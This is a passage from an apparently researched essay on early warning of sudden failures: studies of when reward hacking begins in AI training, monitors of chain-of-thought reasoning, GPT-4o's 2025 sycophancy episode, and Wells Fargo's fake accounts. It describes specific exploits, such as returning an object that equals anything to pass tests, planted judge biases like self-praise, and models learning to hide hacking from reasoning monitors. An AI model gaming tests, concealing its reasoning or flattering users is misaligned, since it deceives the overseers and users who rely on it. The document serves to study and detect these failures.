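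This result concerns a particular class of models. Truong and Truong applied it to language models that developers repeatedly retrain on their own output, and tested it on a very small one with a vocabulary of 50 tokens. For retraining, $\alpha$ equals $1/T$, where $T$ is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the outputs are. The developer could therefore calculate the threshold in advance. At a temperature of 0.9, the model needs more than 10% outside data to remain stable. The proof does not carry over directly to reinforcement learning, because there the reward helps determine which outputs become more common.

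Even within this class, the claim that there is no warning seems too strong. Near the state of equal probabilities, each step multiplies a small deviation by $(1-\beta)\alpha$, which reaches 1 at the threshold. With $\beta = 0.003$, a deviation takes about 6 steps to halve when $\alpha = 0.9$, but about 230 steps when $\alpha = 1$. This effect, called critical slowing down, also precedes the abrupt collapse in the fold model. Entropy would show it only faintly, because near equal probabilities it depends on the squares of the deviations. The probabilities of individual outputs should show it more clearly.

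## Sudden onset of reward hacking in training

Gao and colleagues fitted curves in which quality levels off and then gradually declines. In some training runs, however, the model finds an exploit, a trick that earns reward without doing the task, and within a few dozen steps uses it in most of its answers. Average quality before the discovery gives little warning of this change, so researchers have looked for other signals.

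### Abrupt changes between model sizes

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) carried out an early systematic study of when reward hacking occurs. They wrote nine proxy rewards, each a plausible but flawed version of the true reward, for four simulations: road traffic, the response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They then trained agents of very different sizes on each proxy. With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned less true reward. In four of those five cases, true reward dropped abruptly at a certain size.

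In one traffic simulation, the agent controls a car merging from a ramp onto a busy highway. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy rewards a high average speed. Small agents merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, agents stopped the car on the ramp and left it there. If 20 cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, and one stops while the other 19 speed up to 22, the average speed rises to 20.9, although one passenger never arrives. A car either merges or doesn't, which leaves little room for intermediate behaviour that might have served as a warning.

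Pan and colleagues found the abrupt change by comparing models of different sizes, each trained in its own run, so the result doesn't establish that true reward falls suddenly within a run. The result matters most to a developer who tests a reward on a small model and then uses it to train a larger one. When they varied the length of training in Riverraid, the true reward moved with the proxy at first and then declined.

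A positive correlation between the two rewards did not rule out hacking. In most cases the correlation was lower after training than early on, but it was still clearly positive even where hacking had occurred. This fits the earlier example, in which the correlation between score and quality was still 0.89 halfway to the peak.

Because trends in the rewards gave so little warning, Pan and colleagues tried to recognize problematic agents from their behaviour. Their detectors compared an agent's choices with those of a small agent that people had checked and trusted. Across five tasks and three detectors, the AUCs ranged from 0.45 to 0.89. Each task had only 10 to 23 agents, so an uninformative detector's AUCs would scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13 to 0.21. Only one of the 15 results is more than two standard deviations above 0.5, and that detector scored 0.57 on another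 task. The researchers also left out agents that were hard to classify, which made the test easier. The detectors examined agents after training, so even a perfect AUC would not have shown that they could predict reward hacking in advance.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Within a single run, hacking can seem sudden because the more often a model uses an exploit, the more often training reinforces it. Let $h$ be the share of answers that use the exploit and $g$ its advantage over honest answers at each step. A simple model of its spread is

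$$\frac{dh}{dt} = g\,h\,(1-h).$$

The log-odds, $\ln\frac{h}{1-h}$, then rise by $g$ at every step. If the exploit starts in one answer in 1,000 and $g = 0.1$, its share grows like this:

| Step | 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers using the exploit | 0.1% | 0.7% | 5% | 29% | 75% |

On an ordinary chart, the exploit's share of answers looks flat for 40 steps, although its log-odds rise steadily. A developer who can recognize the exploit could raise an alarm when it appears in 1% of answers, about 46 steps before it reaches half. With 256 answers per step, 1% is only two or three answers, so the developer would have to average over several steps.

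No such count can give warning before the model first uses the exploit. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of using an exploit in any answer, the average wait for the first use is about 3,900 steps at 256 answers per step. Until then, training has no example to reinforce, and the timing of the first use is random. A real run will be less regular than this mathematical model, because the advantage $g$ changes as the AI model gets better at both the task and the exploit.

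### Asking a model what the tests miss

A model might learn how to fool its tests before it does so regularly. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of this in a 14-billion-parameter coding model. They trained it on programming problems and rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed. These tests were incomplete and had three known loopholes. For example, a program could return an object that Python treats as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer would succeed. They measured true performance with a complete set of tests that they did not use in training, and counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the training tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones.

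At each checkpoint (a saved version of the model), they showed the model the same collection of hacks and asked three questions about each program:

1. Does it solve the problem?
2. Would a limited set of tests accept it?
3. Is there a concrete way for it to pass such tests while failing the task?

Two AI judges graded each answer from 0 to 5. The probe score is the share of hacks for which the model got at least 4 on all three questions. Events then unfolded in this order:

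| Event | Approximate training step |
|---|---|
| Score for judging correctness passes its threshold | 27 |
| Score for predicting what tests accept passes its threshold | 47 |
| True performance peaks | 100 |
| Score for explaining exploits passes its threshold | 103 |
| Combined probe score passes 0.35 | 124 |
| Sustained hacking begins (at least 25% of answers in two checks in a row) | 164 |

The combined score gave about 40 steps' warning of sustained hacking. But true performance had peaked 24 steps before the score reached its threshold, and it eventually fell from 0.49 to 0.12. Programs that passed the training tests but only some of the complete tests became more common before outright hacking did, and they probably caused part of the early decline. Two of the component scores rose before the peak, but they might rise just as early in a healthy run, because any good programmer can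 judge whether a program is correct and what a test would accept.

Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. It summarizes their existing runs, and they did not test it as an alarm on new ones. The order of events stayed the same at nearby thresholds.

One test used 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking to check whether the probe adds anything to a plain count of hacks. Where fewer than 5% of current answers were hacks, the hacking rate 20 steps later was 5% if the probe score was low, 18% if it was intermediate and 37% if it was high. The score therefore distinguished checkpoints with similarly low hacking rates. Some of this difference may reflect timing, because high scores tend to come later in training. A developer who had seen similar runs would already expect more hacking at step 150 than at step 80. A stricter test would compare checkpoints from the same step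 of different runs, including runs where hacking never takes hold.

The probe can also give false alarms. At step 180, the researchers copied the model and continued training the copies with different rewards. With the complete tests as the reward, the share of hacks fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, while the probe score stayed near 0.73. After 80 steps they brought back the flawed tests, and sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score apparently measures whether the model has learned to hack, not whether its current reward encourages hacking. A developer who had repaired the tests would get an alarm even though the model rarely hacked. The alarm would still be useful if the developer planned to train the same model on other tests that might have similar holes.

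Beigi and colleagues also searched the model's hidden states for directions that corresponded to the three kinds of knowledge. These internal signals appeared four to seven steps before the matching probe scores. Weakening all three directions lowered the share of hacks by 26 percentage points, which suggests that they play some part in hacking. However, the researchers found the directions using the model at step 200, when hacking was already common, and applied them to earlier checkpoints. The directions would not have been available at step 96 of a first training run. A developer could try directions from a previous run, but the researchers did not test whether they work in a new one.

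### Planted biases in an AI judge

Creative writing and health advice have no automatic tests, so developers often have an AI judge score answers against written criteria, called a rubric. Such judges have biases that nobody has fully mapped, which makes it hard to establish when a model began to exploit one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by planting biases themselves. In their system, CHERRL, the reward is

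$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b,$$

where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is an ordinary judge's score and $b$ is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a friendly closing phrase, praise for the answer itself and a rigid layout. Because the researchers recorded both parts of the reward, they could watch them diverge.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions, with each of the four biases in turn. Reward hacking began in six of the eight runs. They set the onset at the step where the gap between the two rewards and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both passed set levels. They tried 12 combinations of levels and used the most common onset step, with the earliest and latest as a range.

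To explain why the dates differed so much, the researchers measured how strongly each feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps of training. They used the odds ratio, which is the feature's odds among good answers divided by its odds among poor ones. The odds are the number of answers with the feature divided by the number without it. If half of the good answers and a third of the poor ones have the feature, the odds are 1 and 0.5, and the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means that the feature is more common in poor answers.

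| Planted bias and task | Odds ratio | Onset (range) | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise, instructions | 0.53 | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 332 |
| Self-praise, health | 0.57 | 460 (460–466) | 454 | missed |
| Layout, instructions | 0.86 | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 283 |
| Words, health | 0.91 | 91 (91–95) | 86 | missed |
| Friendly closing, health | 1.02 | 68 (68–79) | 75 | missed |
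| Words, instructions | 1.09 | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 169 |

Hacking began earlier in runs where the biased feature was more strongly associated with good answers. This is plausibly because training on the real task already makes the feature more common, which gives the bonus more examples to reinforce. The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is −0.83, but with only six runs, chance would produce a correlation at least this strong about 6% of the time. In the health run with planted words, raising the bonus from 0.5 to 1.0 also moved the onset from step 91 to step 70, and lowering it to 0.3 delayed it to step 133.

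A developer can calculate the odds ratio before any hacking occurs, which is an advantage in an early warning. But the developer must already suspect a particular feature and have a trustworthy measure of quality. The ratio would suit a known weakness of AI judges, such as a preference for long answers.

A second check concerns how fast hacking spreads once it begins. The researchers asked the untrained model to produce each feature on request. It succeeded at least 95% of the time with three of them but only 66% with the layout, which also spread most slowly. There is less time to react when a model can already carry out an exploit perfectly on request.

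The damage from reward hacking varied with the planted bias. On a standard test of health answers, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a planted bias. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1. With the other two biases that led to hacking, the model finished at 43.2 and 44.4, above its starting score but without most of the gain from training. On the instruction task, all three models that learned to hack the reward ended below their starting level.

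### Reading the training logs

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches a training run's logs for the onset of reward hacking. It can read the prompts, answers, rubrics and overall score at each step, but not the clean score or any description of the planted bias. It compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts how often the suspected feature occurs, and narrows down the step at which the feature began to spread.

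The better of the agent's two versions found hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the layout run, where the feature spread so gradually that the agent's estimate was still within the reasonable range. General-purpose coding agents with the same logs also found hacking in every run, but their average errors were between 33 and 70 steps.

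The fixed monitor in the table is an AI model that read three answers, with their written reasoning, at each of 16 steps and judged each step separately. A friendly closing phrase looks harmless in any single answer and becomes suspicious only when it has spread to nearly all of them. The monitor missed the reward hacking in three of the six runs, and in one of the others it put the onset 146 steps too early. Its estimates typically varied by more than 100 steps when the researchers repeated the test, compared with about eight for the agent, so that early estimate is weak evidence that the monitor can give advance warning.

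The agent is limited as a warning system because it analyzed complete logs from finished runs, so it located hacking but did not forecast it. A developer could run it every 20 steps during training, since one analysis cost about five cents, but shortly after the onset it would have few late answers to compare with the early ones. The evaluation also included only the six runs with hacking. Including the two runs without hacking could have provided a first estimate of the false alarm rate, though not a reliable one.

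### Forecasting the date before training

A forecast made before the run begins would give a developer the most warning. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) attempts such a forecast for coding models that can cheat by writing their own tests. It defines onset as the first step at which at least half of the answers are hacks. This is a late definition, since the target may have declined well before then.

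The researchers found that how often a model cheated at the start of training did not determine when the sudden onset of hacking occurred. Some models that initially cheated more took longer to reach it. The same starting model could also reach the onset at very different times depending on the training recipe, meaning the order of the problems, the number of answers per problem and the learning rate (how much the model changes at each step). Even identical recipes led to different onset times because the sampling of answers is random. The researchers therefore forecast a range of times for each recipe.

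Their simulator ignores the model's billions of parameters. For each problem, it tracks the chances that the next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of answers $B_t$ from these chances and updates them roughly according to

$$S_{t+1} \propto \alpha(B_t)\odot S_t + \beta(B_t),$$

where $S_t$ contains the chances for all problems and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. The factor $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens existing tendencies. The term $\beta$ adds new ones, so a hack that earns reward on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. (The working version applies the update to log-odds.) The researchers estimated $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from ten real runs of a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then simulated a model with 4 billion parameters 100 times for each of eight recipes.

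The median forecast differed from the real median by 11.3% on average, which would be about 23 steps for a recipe with an onset at step 200. The rank correlation between predicted and actual onset dates was 0.85, so the simulator was also good at ordering the recipes by risk. For comparison, Deng and colleagues ran each recipe five times and used the median of those runs to predict five more. That gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Real runs did worse because onset dates vary so much between runs that a median of five is unreliable.

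Both methods had zero error on the recipe with the lowest learning rate, one of the eight tested. The likely reason is that most of its runs never reached the onset, and the researchers assigned the last training step as the onset for such runs. Correctly predicting that a run will have no onset is useful, but it is easier than predicting when an onset will occur. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

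The simulator had less of an advantage in forecasting how early hacking might plausibly begin, which a cautious developer would want to know. For the step by which a fifth of the runs would have reached the onset, its loss was 0.079, compared with 0.083 for five real runs. This loss penalizes forecasts that are too late more heavily than those that are too early.

The study's dataset covers 325 runs and 33 recipes, but the 11.3% figure is based on eight recipes, with ten real runs each. The ten small runs used about 133 hours of GPU time, and one run of the larger model used about 49. The simulator therefore saves GPU time when a developer compares more than about three recipes.

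Deng and colleagues also used the forecasts to choose among different orders of problems. In real training, the four orders they picked with the simulator's help delayed the onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. Putting easy problems first made the onset earlier. Sampling more answers per problem did too, perhaps because a rare exploit is then more likely to turn up. If an exploit appears in one answer in 1,000, the chance that a batch includes it is 1.6% with 16 answers and 6.2% with 64.

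The method can work only if the small model also learns to hack. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, a model with 1.5 billion parameters ended with hacks in 8% of its answers, compared with 48% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 65% for one with 14 billion. A simulator that had learned only from the smallest model would have had few examples of the behaviour it was supposed to forecast. Pan and colleagues had the same difficulty with their traffic agents.

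### Warnings during a single answer

A different kind of monitor is designed to detect reward hacking while a model is writing an answer. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built one from the hidden states of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking, then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the two versions' hidden states. For each new answer, the monitor averages the classifier's estimates over all the words and flags the answer if the average is at least 0.5.

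They tested the monitor on models whose training data had included 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, none of which the classifier had seen. Measured against another AI model's judgments of the finished answers, the monitor's F1 scores were between 0.76 and 0.95. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, the signal was strongest near the beginning in Llama but rose towards the end in Qwen, so a developer would have a better chance of stopping a bad answer halfway with Llama.

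This warning comes seconds before an answer is complete. It could stop that answer from reaching a user, but it doesn't predict whether the model will hack more after another 50 steps of training. A developer could run the monitor on every checkpoint and track the average, which rose with the share of hacking examples in the training data. Wilhelm and colleagues did not test this on successive checkpoints of one run. Their models also learned from deliberate demonstrations of hacking, and a model that discovers an exploit by itself may have different hidden states.

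### Exploits that nobody has listed

The forecasts above all depend on knowing the exploit. Deng and colleagues' simulator needs someone to label hacks in the reference runs, and Beigi and colleagues' probe uses a collection of known hacks. But models also find exploits that nobody planned. In Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for surviving as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a simulator bug that held the plane still at the start of the level, where it survived without doing anything.

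A model may switch to another exploit when known ones are blocked. Beigi and colleagues closed two of the three loopholes in their tests at step 180 and left the third open. Within 60 steps, 49% to 61% of answers exploited the remaining loophole. The probe score for that loophole rose 12 to 17 steps before the hacking did, a shorter warning than in the original run. This warning was available only because the researchers knew which loophole was left. The probe's third question doesn't mention any particular exploit, so a developer could also ask it about the model's own recent high-scoring programs. Whether this would reveal a new exploit in time is untested.

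Wang and colleagues' agent faced a more realistic problem because it had to work out for itself what had changed. It sometimes dated the onset well but named the wrong cause. In the run that rewarded friendly closings, its date was only seven steps off, but it gave the cause as padding with commentary. The date may be enough for an alarm, because a developer can pause the run and investigate. However, all the planted features were visible in the words or layout of an answer, and an exploit that made health advice subtly misleading might not be.

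People can do a similar check without knowing the exploit. If 5% of the top-scoring answers at a checkpoint use an exploit, a random sample of 50 of them has a 92% chance of including at least one that does. Recognizing the exploit is harder. Wang and colleagues recommend looking for features that separate late answers from early ones, counting those features at widely spaced checkpoints, and then examining the period in which they spread. A separate measure of quality, such as Beigi and colleagues' complete tests, can reveal damage from an unlisted exploit, but only after it has begun.

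### Written reasoning as a source of warning

Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that plans an exploit may describe it there, where a monitor can detect it even if nobody had listed that exploit beforehand. In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the reasoning often became more candid as training went on. At step 40, the model treated 82% of a fixed set of hacks as correct solutions. By step 200, it acknowledged that 74% of them failed the task. But the reasoning left out about a third of the knowledge of exploits that direct questions revealed.

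Late in 2026, two organisations reported that this source of warning is weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better initial training and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their ability to control what their written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

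The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

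Developers can also weaken the signal by penalizing a model whenever a monitor finds hacking in its reasoning. Deng and colleagues warn that this may teach the model to conceal the hacking instead of giving it up. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms whether or not the model had stopped hacking. Using the monitor only to decide when to pause and inspect a run puts less pressure on the model to conceal hacking.

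## Loss of trust when a hidden fault becomes known

A model that conceals its reward hacking can look healthy until someone discovers the concealment. Similarly, a fault in a bank or a chatbot may grow for years without its customers or users knowing, until a news story or court case reveals it to all of them on the same day. Trust can then collapse without a tipping point, without users influencing one another, and without recovery slowing down first.

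### A fall without a trend

Suppose every user is 90% sure that a service is honest, which is the same as odds of 9 to 1. Evidence then becomes public that is 20 times likelier if the service is dishonest. By Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio of the two likelihoods:

$$\frac{P(\text{honest}\mid E)}{P(\text{dishonest}\mid E)} = \frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{20} = 0.45.$$

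Odds of 0.45 correspond to a probability of 0.45/1.45, or 31%. Trust has fallen 59 percentage points in a day, and a survey taken the day before would have shown no decline.

Surveys might even have found a slight rise. Suppose that evidence of this kind comes out in a given year with a probability of 40% if the service is dishonest and 2% if it is honest, since accusations can be false. A year without such news then gives users a little more reason for trust:

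$$P(\text{honest}\mid\text{no news}) = \frac{0.9\times 0.98}{0.9\times 0.98+0.1\times 0.60} \approx 94\%.$$

The two outcomes, 31% and 94%, average to exactly 90% when weighted by their probabilities. Any belief that follows Bayes' rule averages to its current value in this way, because people who expected to trust a service less next year would already trust it less today. Real people don't follow the rule exactly, but a survey of their trust can still reflect only what they know.

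Suppose that users leave when their trust drops below 50%. The evidence pushes everyone who started between 50% and 95% below that line at once. A user who started at 99% drops to 83% and stays. In this model, only equally strong evidence in the other direction fully reverses the damage. A clean audit that is five times as likely at an honest service as at a dishonest one raises trust from 31% to only 69%.

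People inside the organisation could know about the fault much earlier. Suppose that 1% of an honest bank's customers find an account they don't remember opening, compared with 1.5% of a dishonest bank's customers. Finding such an account would lower a customer's trust in the bank's honesty only from 90% to 86%. An auditor who asks 3,000 random customers would expect about 30 cases at an honest bank and 45 at a dishonest one. Finding 45 is about 27 times as likely at a dishonest bank as at an honest one, so it is stronger evidence than the public eventually gets.

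### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users at the expense of honesty. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

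OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included fresher data and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. An earlier OpenAI account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

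Before the release, the model's results on standard tests of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version in a trial seemed to like it, but such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the kind of feedback that training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in such a trial whether or not its answers are good.

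The only warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model before its release. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague unease against two sets of encouraging numbers and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

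The testers were uneasy before the release, but OpenAI does not report how many days before, or how often they had been uneasy about earlier versions. GPT-4o had received five major updates in its first year. If testers had been similarly uneasy about three that turned out well, their unease would have preceded a real problem one time in four. That might still justify a few days' delay, since waiting does little harm compared with misleading millions of people.

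OpenAI watched early use and feedback for two days after everyone had the update, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, and the rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its checks. It said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even if the evidence was only qualitative and the trial results looked good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned an extra trial stage in which volunteers would give direct feedback. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers and, in its first account, to users' long-term satisfaction.

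Later evidence about the effect on users consists mostly of individual stories. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* discusses a *Rolling Stone* article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. It argues that the update made this problem much worse, but notes that the problem existed before the update and that its frequency was unknown. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) followed an article by the journalist Kashmir Hill about chatbot answers that had sent people "spiraling". The sycophantic version was available for less than a week, so its effect is hard to separate from that of ChatGPT in general.

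Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports that users left. The case is therefore good evidence that a fault can pass tests and trials unnoticed, but not that its discovery destroyed users' trust.

### Wells Fargo's unwanted accounts

For almost two decades, Wells Fargo, a large American bank, tried to increase the average number of products it sold per household. This was its measure of cross-selling, which means selling further products to existing customers. The goal was eight, because it rhymed with "great". Tanglis (2016), in *The “King of Cross-Sell” and the Race to Eight*, traced the average through the bank's annual reports. It rose from 3.2 in 1998 to 5.95 in 2009. It dipped to 5.70 in 2010, when the bank began to include customers of Wachovia, which it had taken over, and reached 6.27 in the second quarter of 2016.

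On 8 September 2016, regulators announced that Wells Fargo would pay $185 million to settle claims about its sales practices. Its employees might have opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for some 565,000 credit cards without customers' permission. The bank's independent directors then commissioned an investigation. Their *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) found that managers had ranked branches and employees against sales goals they often knew were unattainable, and that many employees feared losing their jobs for missing them.

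Several other measures had deteriorated for years while the sales metric rose:

| Measure | Early figure | Worst period | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products per household | 5.5 (2007) | 6.16 (2013) | 6.27 (second quarter) |
| New accounts that customers put money into | About 90% (2005) | Below 80% (2012) | Above 95% |
| Allegations of sales misconduct per quarter | 288 (second quarter, 2007) | 1,469 (fourth quarter, 2013) | 958 (first quarter) |
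| Resulting dismissals and resignations per quarter | 61 (second quarter, 2007) | 447 (fourth quarter, 2013) | 162 (first quarter) |

The workforce also changed greatly over this period, but allegations per employee still nearly tripled between 2007 and the end of 2013, and dismissals and resignations per employee quadrupled. An earlier series also shows a rise in cases of sales manipulation, from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004.

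The bank also came close to running a yearly experiment, because each January until 2013 it raised daily sales targets for a campaign called "Jump into January". Every year from 2008 onwards, customers put money into a smaller share of the accounts opened in January than of those opened in an average month. January may differ in other ways, but regional managers had already complained that the campaign produced worse accounts.

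The problem left almost no trace in the sales metric, so even a perfect statistical analysis of the metric's history would have revealed very little. The investigators recalculated the metric for May 2011 to July 2015 without the accounts that had never received money, and it changed by at most 0.02 products per household in any quarter. When they also removed possibly unauthorized credit cards and accounts with suspicious deposits, it changed by at most 0.04, or less than 1%. One likely reason is that the bank generally closed empty accounts within 60 to 90 days, so few were open at any one time.

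### Twelve years of internal warnings

In August 2004, a manager in the bank's investigations unit wrote a report that attributed cheating by employees to their fear of losing their jobs and their belief that they could not otherwise meet their goals. The report warned that the bank could lose customers and its reputation if people came to believe its staff acted unethically. It recommended that the bank consider reducing or eliminating sales goals, and pointed to two other banks that had dismissed far fewer employees for such misconduct after revising their incentives. The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* lists this investigation among the "red flags" at the bank.

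The report reached the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, among others, but Wells Fargo's investigators found no evidence that anyone passed it further up. A later memo to Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, left out the report's content. The bank abolished its sales goals only in 2016, after the settlement.

Managers who saw the numbers often found them reassuring. By 2013, the bank was dismissing about 1% of its branch-banking staff each year for sales misconduct. The chief executive, John Stumpf, concluded that the other 99% were doing their jobs correctly, although the 1% included only people who had been caught. He also trusted surveys in which customers and employees said they were satisfied.

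Internal auditors made a similar mistake. In 2011 and again in December 2013, they rated the bank's controls on sales misconduct "Effective" because the bank was finding offenders and dismissing them. By that standard, a rise in dismissals could look like a success. In 2012 they also concluded that pay plans balanced sales with service and quality, but they had mainly read the plans and had not interviewed the bankers who were paid under them.

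The board also received incomplete information. In May 2015, directors heard that an investigation had led to 230 dismissals. Internal figures showed 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, but managers had removed a reference to the overall rate from the presentation. The board learned only from the settlement that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people over five years.

Some of the warning measures became targets. In 2010 the bank began to tie district managers' pay to the share of new accounts that had money in them, and by the end of 2013 it had extended this to branch staff. Some employees briefly moved a customer's money into a new account so that the account would count. The head of the Arizona region told a manager to keep branches above a guideline of 87.5% and reminded him of the "opportunity costs" of reaching 100%. Employees also entered false phone numbers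 so that dissatisfied customers would not get a survey call, and in one branch they deleted at least 192 customers' numbers.

The improvement after 2013 is hard to interpret. Lower sales goals and better supervision probably helped. But employees who were paid for accounts with money in them had a reason to fake deposits. The bank also paused its active search for misconduct in late 2013 and early 2014, which would have reduced the number of cases it found. Still, the count of suspicious deposits fell from late 2013 until the data end in July 2015, which suggests at least part of the improvement was real.

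### What customers did after the settlement

The bank's customer surveys followed the pattern in the Bayesian example. Monthly figures from Wells Fargo (2016), Wells Fargo (2017) and Fox Business' *Account Openings Decline at Wells Fargo* give these scores:

| | Oct 2015 | Feb 2016 | Aug 2016 | Sept 2016 | Oct 2016 | Feb 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer loyalty | 61.2% | 62.1% | 62.6% | 57.7% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
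| Satisfaction with latest visit | 77.4% | 77.8% | 78.0% | 75.7% | 73.9% | 77.5% |

Loyalty rose slightly in the year before the settlement and then fell by ten points in two months. False phone numbers may have inflated the earlier scores, but they would have hidden a decline only if the practice had been spreading.

There were public warnings before the September 2016 settlement. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued in May 2015. The available loyalty scores show no response to the lawsuit. The settlement was much stronger evidence than the newspaper's interviews with employees because it came with official findings and an estimate of the number of accounts involved.

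However, few customers left. In October 2016, customers opened 44% fewer checking accounts than a year earlier but closed only 3% more accounts. Because the month had one fewer working day than October 2015, closures per working day rose about 8%. The number of people actively using a checking account was up 3.9%. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo opens fewer accounts after scandal, but deposits still climb* (2016) reported that deposits had also grown by 7% over the year.

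Even the fall in new accounts was only partly due to distrust. The bank had cut its marketing, and it ended sales goals on 1 October, so employees no longer had a reason to push accounts on people who didn't want them. The number of active customers was still growing in February 2017, though only by 1.9% a year. Trust can collapse much faster than the number of users, because a bank's customers have to move their salary payments and bills before they can leave, while a newcomer can choose another bank.

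### The "trust thermocline"

In one popular explanation for sudden departures, users do notice the decline but put up with it. John Bull, a historian and journalist, called this the "trust thermocline" in a Twitter thread that upcarta, a site for recommended reading, dates to 3 November 2022. A thermocline is a layer of water in which the temperature drops sharply with depth. According to Bull, publishers and online services raise their prices a little or make their product slightly worse each year, and people keep paying because they are used to the product or service and leaving takes effort. Then many of them leave at about the same time, and reversing the latest changes does not bring them back.

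The first part is plausible, since leaving a service often takes time and effort. The claim that people leave together needs a further assumption. Suppose a service gets steadily worse, and users tolerate this for five years on average. If their tolerance follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of two years, no more than 1.7% of them leave in any month, and the middle two-thirds leave over four years. For 13% to leave in a single month, the standard deviation would have to be only about three months. Departures could also bunch together if users follow their friends, or if a public event reaches everyone at once.

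Even when tolerance varies by only three months, departures would give some warning. The decline would drive away about 0.15% of users a month nine months before the midpoint of the exodus, and about 1.8% a month six months before it. On a service with ordinary churn of 2% a month, total departures would nearly double by then. A company that counted departures each month could notice this, whereas the Bayesian collapse gives no such sign.

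Bull's evidence is his experience as an adviser. He gives no figures and names no company that has already lost its users in this way. Companies also hire him to explain why their readers suddenly left, so he is less likely to hear from those that raised prices every year and kept their customers. This is the selection problem that Boettiger and Hastings described for historical collapses.

Bull wrote the thread because he expected something similar to happen at Twitter. After Twitter broke down for several hours, Every's *What happens when you breach the trust thermocline* returned to the idea and asked whether users would now leave. So far, they seemed to be staying. The article reintroduced an essay on the thermocline by Gareth Edwards, who had argued that companies can degrade a successful product for a while without losing its users. Bull had set no deadline, so the fact that users stayed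 does not prove him wrong.

Neither of this section's cases supports the full claim. Wells Fargo's loyalty scores did not fall unnoticed before the settlement, most customers stayed, and half of the lost loyalty returned within five months of the October low. The problem with GPT-4o was clear within days. A slowly increasing harm did drive listeners away from Pandora, but they left gradually.

Bull's practical advice has better support. He tells companies to listen to grumbling, and says that employees who deal with customers know where the breaking point is, though he doesn't. Wells Fargo's regional managers knew that the sales goals were producing useless accounts, and OpenAI's testers sensed that something was wrong. In both cases people knew about the fault, but nobody had worked out when users would leave.

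### Checking for the fault itself

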